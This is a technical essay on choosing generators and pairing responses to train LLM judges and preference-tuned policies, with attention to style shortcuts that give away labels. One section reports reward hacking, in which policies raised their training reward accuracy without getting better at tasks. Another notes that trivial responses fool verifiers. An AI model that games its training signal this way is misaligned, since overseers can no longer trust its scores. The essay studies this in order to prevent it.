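| Errors it misses | 2,400 | 1,245 |
| Share missed | 32% | 83% |

The weak generator produces almost twice as many missed errors from the same number of samples. The strong generator would need a pass rate of about 0.71 or lower to match it. If a strong response costs five times as much, the same budget yields only 249 missed errors from the strong generator.

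The strong generator is better when training is the main constraint. If the developer can train on only 1,500 incorrect responses, the strong generator's set contains 1,245 that the starting model misses, compared with about 480 in a random selection of the same size from the weak generator.

The developer could also run the starting model on all 7,500 of the weak generator's errors and train only on the 2,400 it accepts. Singh and colleagues filtered their data for a similar purpose, keeping only pairs that received at least one wrong verdict. But the errors a judge misses in a weak generator's work may differ from those it misses in a strong one's. The 4.1-point average gain from training on strong responses suggests the source matters. However, those judges learned from pairs, so the correct responses may also have contributed.

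Some training methods discard the most instructive errors. FARE dropped an example if none of the judge's four critiques reached the labelled verdict. If the four verdicts were independent and had the detection rates in the table, this filter would keep 99 per cent of the weak generator's errors but only 53 per cent of the strong generator's. FARE-20B started from a better verifier than Qwen2.5-72B, so it probably lost fewer errors.

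Training only on errors that the starting model misses also has drawbacks. Some of these "errors" may be correct responses that were mislabelled, and this selection raises their share of the data. Others may be too hard for the judge, which might then memorise the response or learn an irrelevant cue. Easy errors are useful too, because untrained verifiers can fail on very simple ones. According to *Checking the Checkers*, responses consisting of a single symbol or a generic opening phrase fooled Llama-3-70B 81 per cent of the time on average, and Qwen2.5-72B 67 per cent. A judge trained only on a strong generator's polished errors might still accept such responses.

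Judges are especially likely to accept the starting model's own errors, so by the argument above these errors should be particularly useful for training. Singh and colleagues excluded them from every training set to avoid this bias. Comparing judges trained with and without them would show whether they reduce the bias.

Newer generators would solve many of the study's problems almost every time, so a developer would need harder seed questions to get errors. The detection rates would also change. A developer can estimate the new rates by running the judge's starting model on a few hundred incorrect responses from each candidate generator and having people check the labels of the responses the model accepts.

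## One pair of generators against a pool: when style gives away the label

A developer who samples equally from a weak and a strong generator gets most of the correct responses from the strong one. If the two also write in different styles, a judge can predict many labels from style without checking the reasoning. Style is then a shortcut feature, a surface property that predicts the label but doesn't affect whether the response is correct.

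The most direct evidence on this problem comes from experiments that train models to write responses. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) compared preference data from one fixed pair of generators with data from many. In the single-pair data, the larger generator's response is always labeled as better, so anything that identifies the larger generator gives away the label.

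### The case for a single pair

The study uses direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train the policy, the model that writes responses, whereas V-STaR used it to train a verifier. The score has the same form as V-STaR's, but Curci and colleagues divide it by the response's length in tokens. The policy learns from the contrast between the preferred and rejected responses, rather than only imitating the preferred one.

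In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue that this contrast can improve a policy even when neither response is better than what the policy already writes. In a pilot test, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs from weaker models. DPO on these pairs raised its average benchmark score from 63.9 to 64.5, while training it to imitate only the preferred responses lowered the score to 56.1.

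Their main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had not yet had preference training. In the standard preference data for this model, GPT-4o chose among responses from much larger models, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but paired each response from Qwen2.5 3B with one from Qwen2.5 1.5B, and always preferred the 3B model's response. The policy's average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the standard data. The same generators also worked for OLMo-2-7B-SFT, which reached 55.0 with their pairs and 54.8 with its own standard data.

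Size was also a good guide to quality. GPT-4o's labels matched the size rule on 80.5 per cent of the pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels for the same responses gave an average of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the size rule.

A theorem about a simpler kind of model helps explain the result. In logistic regression, each model is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the ideal one. Training a student to prefer a better teacher's labels over a worse teacher's moves the student along the difference between the two teachers. Because the better teacher points closer to the ideal, this difference points partly towards it too, even if both teachers are worse than the student. The student improves when

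(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀*N*.

Here α_c, α_r and α₀ are the cosines of the angles that the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student make with the ideal direction. *N* measures how much the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's errors. Random errors rarely line up in a space with many dimensions, so *N* is usually small. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least nine in ten pairs of teachers with 70 and 60 per cent accuracy help a student with 80 per cent accuracy.

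Real generators, however, are not random draws. Two models from one family can differ in a habit that appears in every response, and Curci and colleagues argue that such habits can obscure the difference in quality.

An experiment by Geng and colleagues shows how strongly DPO can amplify a stylistic habit. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct originally wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. After DPO on pairs where the preferred response had three headings and the rejected one had two, it wrote 81.1, turning almost every word into a heading. When both responses in each pair had three headings, the average after training was 6.1. The experiment supports delta learning, because the model went far beyond the examples in the preferred direction. It also suggests that if better responses merely happened to have more headings, DPO might amplify the headings too.

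### How often style picks the preferred response

Suppose a feature that a response either has or lacks, such as bold text, appears in a share *p*_c of preferred responses and *p*_r of rejected ones. A rule that uses only this feature could pick the response with bold text and choose at random if both or neither have it.

Let *a* be the share of pairs in which only the preferred response has bold text, and *b* the share in which only the rejected one does. The rule is right in all of the first group, wrong in all of the second, and right half the time in the remaining 1 − *a* − *b*. Its accuracy is

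*a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)/2 = 1/2 + (*a* − *b*)/2.

Pairs in which both responses have bold text add equally to *p*_c and *p*_r, so *a* − *b* = *p*_c − *p*_r. If bold text is more common in rejected responses, the rule can pick the response without it. In either case, its accuracy is

1/2 + |*p*_c − *p*_r|/2.

If the larger generator uses bold text in 80 per cent of its responses and the smaller one in 20 per cent, the rule is right 80 per cent of the time. Curci and colleagues assume that the two responses are independent when they derive the formula, but the argument above holds without that assumption.

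An average over the whole dataset can hide a difference in style between the generators. Suppose the larger generator uses bold text in 80 per cent of its maths responses and 20 per cent of its code responses, while the smaller one does the opposite. With equal amounts of maths and code, the overall difference is zero. But a model that can distinguish maths from code can apply a different rule to each and still identify the generator correctly 80 per cent of the time.

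#### What a pool changes

With a fixed pair of generators, style is associated with the label in the same way in every example. With a pool, the generator that uses more bold text might write the preferred response in one example and the rejected response in the next. The association then depends on the average of *p*_c − *p*_r over all the pairs of generators, where positive and negative differences can cancel.

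Style differences between generators cancel completely only if the labels depend on quality alone and style is unrelated to quality across the pool. If better models also tend to write longer responses, length will still predict the label, however many generators there are.

The cancellation depends on each generator being preferred in some pairs and rejected in others, which can also happen with only two generators. Suppose a judge prefers the bold-text generator in only 60 per cent of pairs. Bold text then appears in 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56 per cent of preferred responses and 44 per cent of rejected ones, and the accuracy of the bold-text rule falls from 80 to 56 per cent. A large pool would help less if the same models always won.

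The formula also covers only one feature at a time. A language model can combine many features to identify a generator, then use how often that generator wins or loses to predict the label. This shortcut can remain even if no single feature predicts the label.

### Training on single pairs

Curci and colleagues started from the preference dataset for OLMo2-1B-SFT, a small open model. Several generators wrote the original responses, and an LLM judge ranked them. The team kept the prompts and replaced the responses with new ones from five fixed pairs of generators, sampled at temperature 0.2.

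The team first trained six other policies with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using Qwen3-4B over Qwen3-0.6B as the single pair. The original data did better for all six, and the single pair made three of them worse than before training. The dataset was not designed for these policies, so the team then trained OLMo2-1B-SFT itself to check whether that mismatch was the cause. The original data raised its average over four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while the five single pairs lowered it by 0.14 points on average.

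The next table gives the results for each pair. The column for four other policies averages the results for Qwen2-1.5B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen1.5-4B and Mistral-7B over seven benchmarks.

| Preferred generator over rejected generator | Preferred response is longer | Change in OLMo2-1B-SFT (points) | Average change in four other policies (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B over Qwen3-0.6B | 82% | +0.5 | 0.0 |
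| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 81% | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87% | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | 48% | −0.9 | +0.5 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | 44% | −0.4 | +1.0 |
| Original data | 55% | +4.8 | +2.5 |

Always picking the longer response would be right more than 80 per cent of the time on the Qwen and Gemma pairs, but no better than chance on the OLMo pairs. The OLMo pairs also fell well short of the original data on average, so length alone can't explain the failure. Dividing the DPO score by length also already weakens the effect of length.

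#### Signs of a shortcut

Reward accuracy is the share of training pairs in which the policy's DPO score is higher for the preferred response. Curci and colleagues report that it differed by about 27 per cent between the two kinds of data, with the single pairs higher. The policies trained on single pairs had thus learned to separate preferred from rejected responses better, but they gained less on the benchmarks. The team interprets this as reward hacking, in which a model improves its training score without becoming better at the task.

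That reading is plausible, but the high accuracy could have another explanation. The team assumes that the quality gap within pairs is the same in both datasets, but the datasets share only their prompts. Responses from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B may differ more in quality than the two responses in an original pair, which would make them easier to separate on quality alone. A larger quality gap would not explain why the benchmark scores barely moved.

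The team then tested whether formatting alone could identify the preferred response. They described each response to GSM8K's grade-school maths problems by 11 features, including bold text, bullet points, boxed answers and hash marks before the answer, but not length. A logistic regression on these features reached an AUROC (called AUC in the LiLaVe study) of 83 per cent for one of the OLMo pairs. For another pair, which the team chose as an extreme case, it reached 100 per cent, meaning that every preferred response scored higher than every rejected one.

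These classifiers show that the maths responses contained a strong shortcut, but not that the policies used it or that the original multi-model data lacked one. The team considered it impractical to remove all such features from a large, varied dataset, so they tested the idea indirectly by adding generators.

### Nine generators without a judge

For the larger pool, Curci and colleagues sorted nine generators into high, middle and low tiers by their scores on instruction-following, maths and programming tests. They could not rely on size to rank models from different families, since Gemma 2 2B, for example, beats Qwen1.5-4B on their benchmarks. For each prompt, they picked two tiers at random, then one model from each, and labelled the response from the higher tier as preferred.

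They also tried an intermediate version with seven of the eight generators from the earlier pairs. Three models always wrote the preferred responses, and the other four always wrote the rejected ones. The table shows the average change over seven benchmarks, in points.

| Policy | Single pairs (average of five) | Seven generators | Nine generators | Original data with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
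| Qwen2-1.5B | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Nine generators did better than the average single pair for three of the four policies. Averaged over all four, they closed a little over a quarter of the gap between single pairs and the original data.

These results modestly support generator diversity. A developer who happened to choose OLMo 2 32B over 1B would have gained 0.95 points on average, almost the same as the 1.01 points from nine generators. Most of the nine also differ from the generators in the single pairs, so response quality changed along with variety.

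The benefit was also limited to instruction-following. Using nine generators raised scores on IFEval, which tests this skill, by 2.3 to 9.1 points. Across the other six benchmarks, the average gain was about 0.1 points, compared with 0.2 for the single pairs. The larger pool had no overall advantage on GSM8K and MATH, the benchmarks closest to the seed questions in answer-graded data.

The tier system may have limited the benefit because it left much of the shortcut in place. High-tier models always wrote preferred responses, low-tier models always wrote rejected ones, and only the middle tier changed roles. The high tier wrote two-thirds of the preferred responses, so by the formula, a rule based only on whether a high-tier model wrote a response would be right 83 per cent of the time. A rule based on all three tiers would always be right. A fairer test would compare pairs from two generators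 with pairs from nine, using generators of similar quality in both sets and an LLM judge to label all the pairs.

#### Reconciling the two studies

Curci and colleagues used a different pair, policy and set of benchmarks from Geng and colleagues' best experiment, which trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B, so both sets of results can be right. Geng and colleagues also found that the choice of pair matters. The Tülu policy reached only 59.3 with Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B, and pairing Qwen2.5 72B with the 14B or 32B version made the policy worse than before training.

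The experiment with GPT-4o's labels is some evidence against a harmful shortcut in the best pair. GPT-4o reversed 19.5 per cent of the labels. If those reversals had nothing to do with style, they cut every style difference between preferred and rejected responses to 0.805 − 0.195 = 61 per cent of its original size. The average score still did not improve. But GPT-4o might favour the 3B model's style, and its labels would then have left more of the shortcut intact.

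### One generator on both sides

Neither study tested pairs with both responses from the same generator. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, did so in experiments on safety. They used DPO on six policies with 7 or 8 billion parameters and compared three main sources of pairs:

- several responses from the policy itself, with a reward model picking the best and worst;
- responses from a pool of six or eleven models, with a reward model again picking the best and worst;
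- a fixed arrangement in which GPT-4o or another larger model wrote the preferred response and the policy wrote the rejected one.

The safety measure was how often prompts designed to elicit harmful content succeeded. The policies trained on their own responses were the safest, followed by those trained on the pools, and the fixed arrangements gave the worst results. With GPT-4o's responses as the preferred ones, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few training steps, and a simple linear classifier could separate the preferred responses from the rejected ones by a wide margin.

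The order is what the formula would predict if style were the main problem. It doesn't prove that style is the cause, because the single generator was also the policy in training, and a policy might learn more from responses in its own style for other reasons. On general benchmarks, the source of the pairs made almost no difference, so the effect may be specific to safety, where stock refusal phrases are an easy cue.

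### The same shortcut in answer-graded data

When the label comes from checking a response against a known answer, recognising the generator no longer reveals the label with certainty, but it can still help a judge guess. Suppose a developer samples equally from a weak generator with a pass rate of 20 per cent and a strong one with a pass rate of 50 per cent. Of every 200 responses, the weak generator writes 20 correct and 80 incorrect, and the strong generator writes 50 of each.

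The strong generator therefore writes 50 of the 70 correct responses (71 per cent) and 50 of the 130 incorrect ones (38 per cent). If its style is unmistakable, the formula gives 1/2 + (0.714 − 0.385)/2, so a judge with no mathematical ability could pick the correct response in about 66 per cent of random pairs.

Breaking down the pairs shows where this advantage comes from. The shares assume the same pass rates on every question.

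| Correct response from | Incorrect response from | Share of pairs | Does the style rule pick the correct response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| strong | weak | 44% | always |
| strong | strong | 27% | half the time |
| weak | weak | 18% | half the time |
| weak | strong | 11% | never |

The style rule is right for 80 per cent of cross-generator pairs. If FARE spread its 20 responses over twelve generators and paired them freely, which is unclear from its description, nearly all its pairs would be cross-generator.

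For equal samples from two generators whose pass rates differ by *d* and average *m*, the style rule's accuracy on random pairs is

1/2 + *d* / [8*m*(1 − *m*)].

The same difference in pass rate makes style a better predictor of the label when both generators are very good or very bad. Pass rates of 65 and 95 per cent also differ by 30 points, but the style rule would be right 73 per cent of the time. A less distinctive style weakens the cue in proportion. If a feature appears in 80 per cent of the strong generator's responses and 30 per cent of the weak one's, the rule's accuracy in the original example falls from 66 to 58 per cent.

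#### Pairing within one generator

If both responses in every pair come from the same generator, its style appears equally on the correct and incorrect sides. The difference in the formula is then zero, and the style rule does no better than guessing. Singh and colleagues built their pairs this way in the shelf-life study for that reason.

In the example, keeping only within-generator pairs means discarding the 55 per cent of pairs that compare two generators. A developer could keep more by balancing the cross-generator pairs, so that for each pair in which the weak generator was right and the strong one wrong, there is one with the roles reversed. This retains 67 per cent of the pairs and still removes the style cue on average. It also trains the judge to compare different models, which within-generator pairs do not. The developer should balance each subject separately, since opposite cues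 in maths and law would otherwise cancel in the total but remain within each subject.

Verification examples need a different remedy because the judge evaluates one response at a time. In the example, responses in the strong generator's style are correct half the time, while those in the weak generator's style are correct only a fifth of the time. A developer can stop style from predicting correctness by keeping equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses from each generator, which means discarding 60 of the weak generator's 80 incorrect responses. The developer could also keep all 80 and give each a quarter of the normal weight in training.

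Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) encountered the same confound in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. One "prover" wrote mostly correct solutions and another wrote mostly incorrect ones, so a verifier could learn to recognise the prover instead of checking the solution.

Neither remedy removes cues that correlate with correctness within a single generator. If a generator writes more when it is stuck, its incorrect responses will be longer, and a judge can learn to penalize long responses. A developer can look for such cues by training a simple classifier on formatting and length, as Curci and colleagues did for formatting. An AUROC well above 50 per cent would be a warning, although some features, such as a missing final answer, are legitimate reasons to reject a response.

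### Temperature and template

The formula applies to any choice that affects both the pass rate and the appearance of a response. Suppose a generator has a pass rate of 90 per cent at a low temperature and 80 per cent at a high one, with equally many samples from each. A judge that could always recognise the temperature, and used nothing else, would pick the correct response in 60 per cent of random pairs of one correct and one incorrect response.

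But temperature is hard to recognise in a single response unless it is high enough to make the text incoherent. If a sign of high temperature, such as an odd word choice, appears in 30 per cent of high-temperature responses and 10 per cent of low-temperature ones, the figure drops to 52 per cent. Moderate temperatures are therefore unlikely to create much of a shortcut. A very high temperature could, because it both lowers the pass rate and leaves visible traces.

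Templates are a greater risk because they are often meant to change the layout. If a step-by-step template gives a pass rate of 70 per cent and a direct-answer template 40 per cent, a judge that recognises the template would be right in 65 per cent of random pairs. The template cue is almost as strong as the generator cue above.

Within-generator pairing does not solve this, because the two responses can still follow different templates, as in the shelf-life study. There are two ways to remove the cue:

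- **Draw the template once per question**, as FARE's developers may have done. This loses no pairs.
- **Pair only responses with the same template.** This allows several templates per question but is costly. Twenty responses at a pass rate of 0.9 supply about 34 pairs on average, while four separate groups of five supply only about 7 in total.

For verification examples, the developer would need to balance correct and incorrect responses under each template, as well as drawing the template once per question. Without that balance, a judge could still learn that responses with visible steps are more often correct.

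### From policies to judges

All the experiments on fixed pairs and pools trained policies of at most 8 billion parameters. None trained a separate judge and tested whether it could tell correct responses from incorrect ones.

The shortcut probably carries over to reward models. A reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss learns from the same kind of pairs as a DPO policy, and any feature that separates chosen from rejected responses can reduce the loss.

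The results from single-pair DPO may overstate the danger for answer-graded data, though. With a fixed pair, a model that recognises the generators can bring its loss close to zero and has little left to learn. In the answer-graded example, the style rule fails on a fifth of the cross-generator pairs and doesn't help on pairs from the same generator, so the judge can reduce its loss further only by finding something else that predicts the label, such as the reasoning.

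A developer can check whether a finished judge relies on style by splitting the cross-generator test pairs into those where the strong generator is correct and those where the weak one is. A judge that relies on style will do much better on the first group. Its overall accuracy could still look respectable, because in the example the first group is four times as large.

#### Learning weights for a pool

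A developer might learn how much weight to give each example instead of balancing the data by hand. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) train a reward model on weighted examples and measure its loss on a small, trusted target set. They then calculate how changing each weight would affect that loss, and adjust the weights to reduce it. The weights can also be a function of an example's content, so that they apply to new data.

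The team trained a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters on about 155,000 human preferences, with maths, science and coding preferences as the target. Weighting lowered the loss on unseen target examples by 15 per cent, to 0.578, compared with 0.619 for the best method that only selected examples. A 15 per cent reduction means the loss without weighting was about 0.68, barely below the 0.69 of a model that gives every response the same score, so the starting point was weak.

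Driss and colleagues did not vary the generators, so their work bears on generator pools only indirectly. Their data sources differ in who labeled the responses, including people, bots and Gemini 3 Flash, and Gemini labeled the same responses as the people did. Their method could in principle reduce the weight of pairs that teach a style shortcut, but only if the shortcut fails on the target set. If the strong generator's style also predicts the label there, the learned weights could reinforce the shortcut. A suitable target set would have carefully checked labels and pairs in which both responses come from the same generator, preferably one outside the pool.
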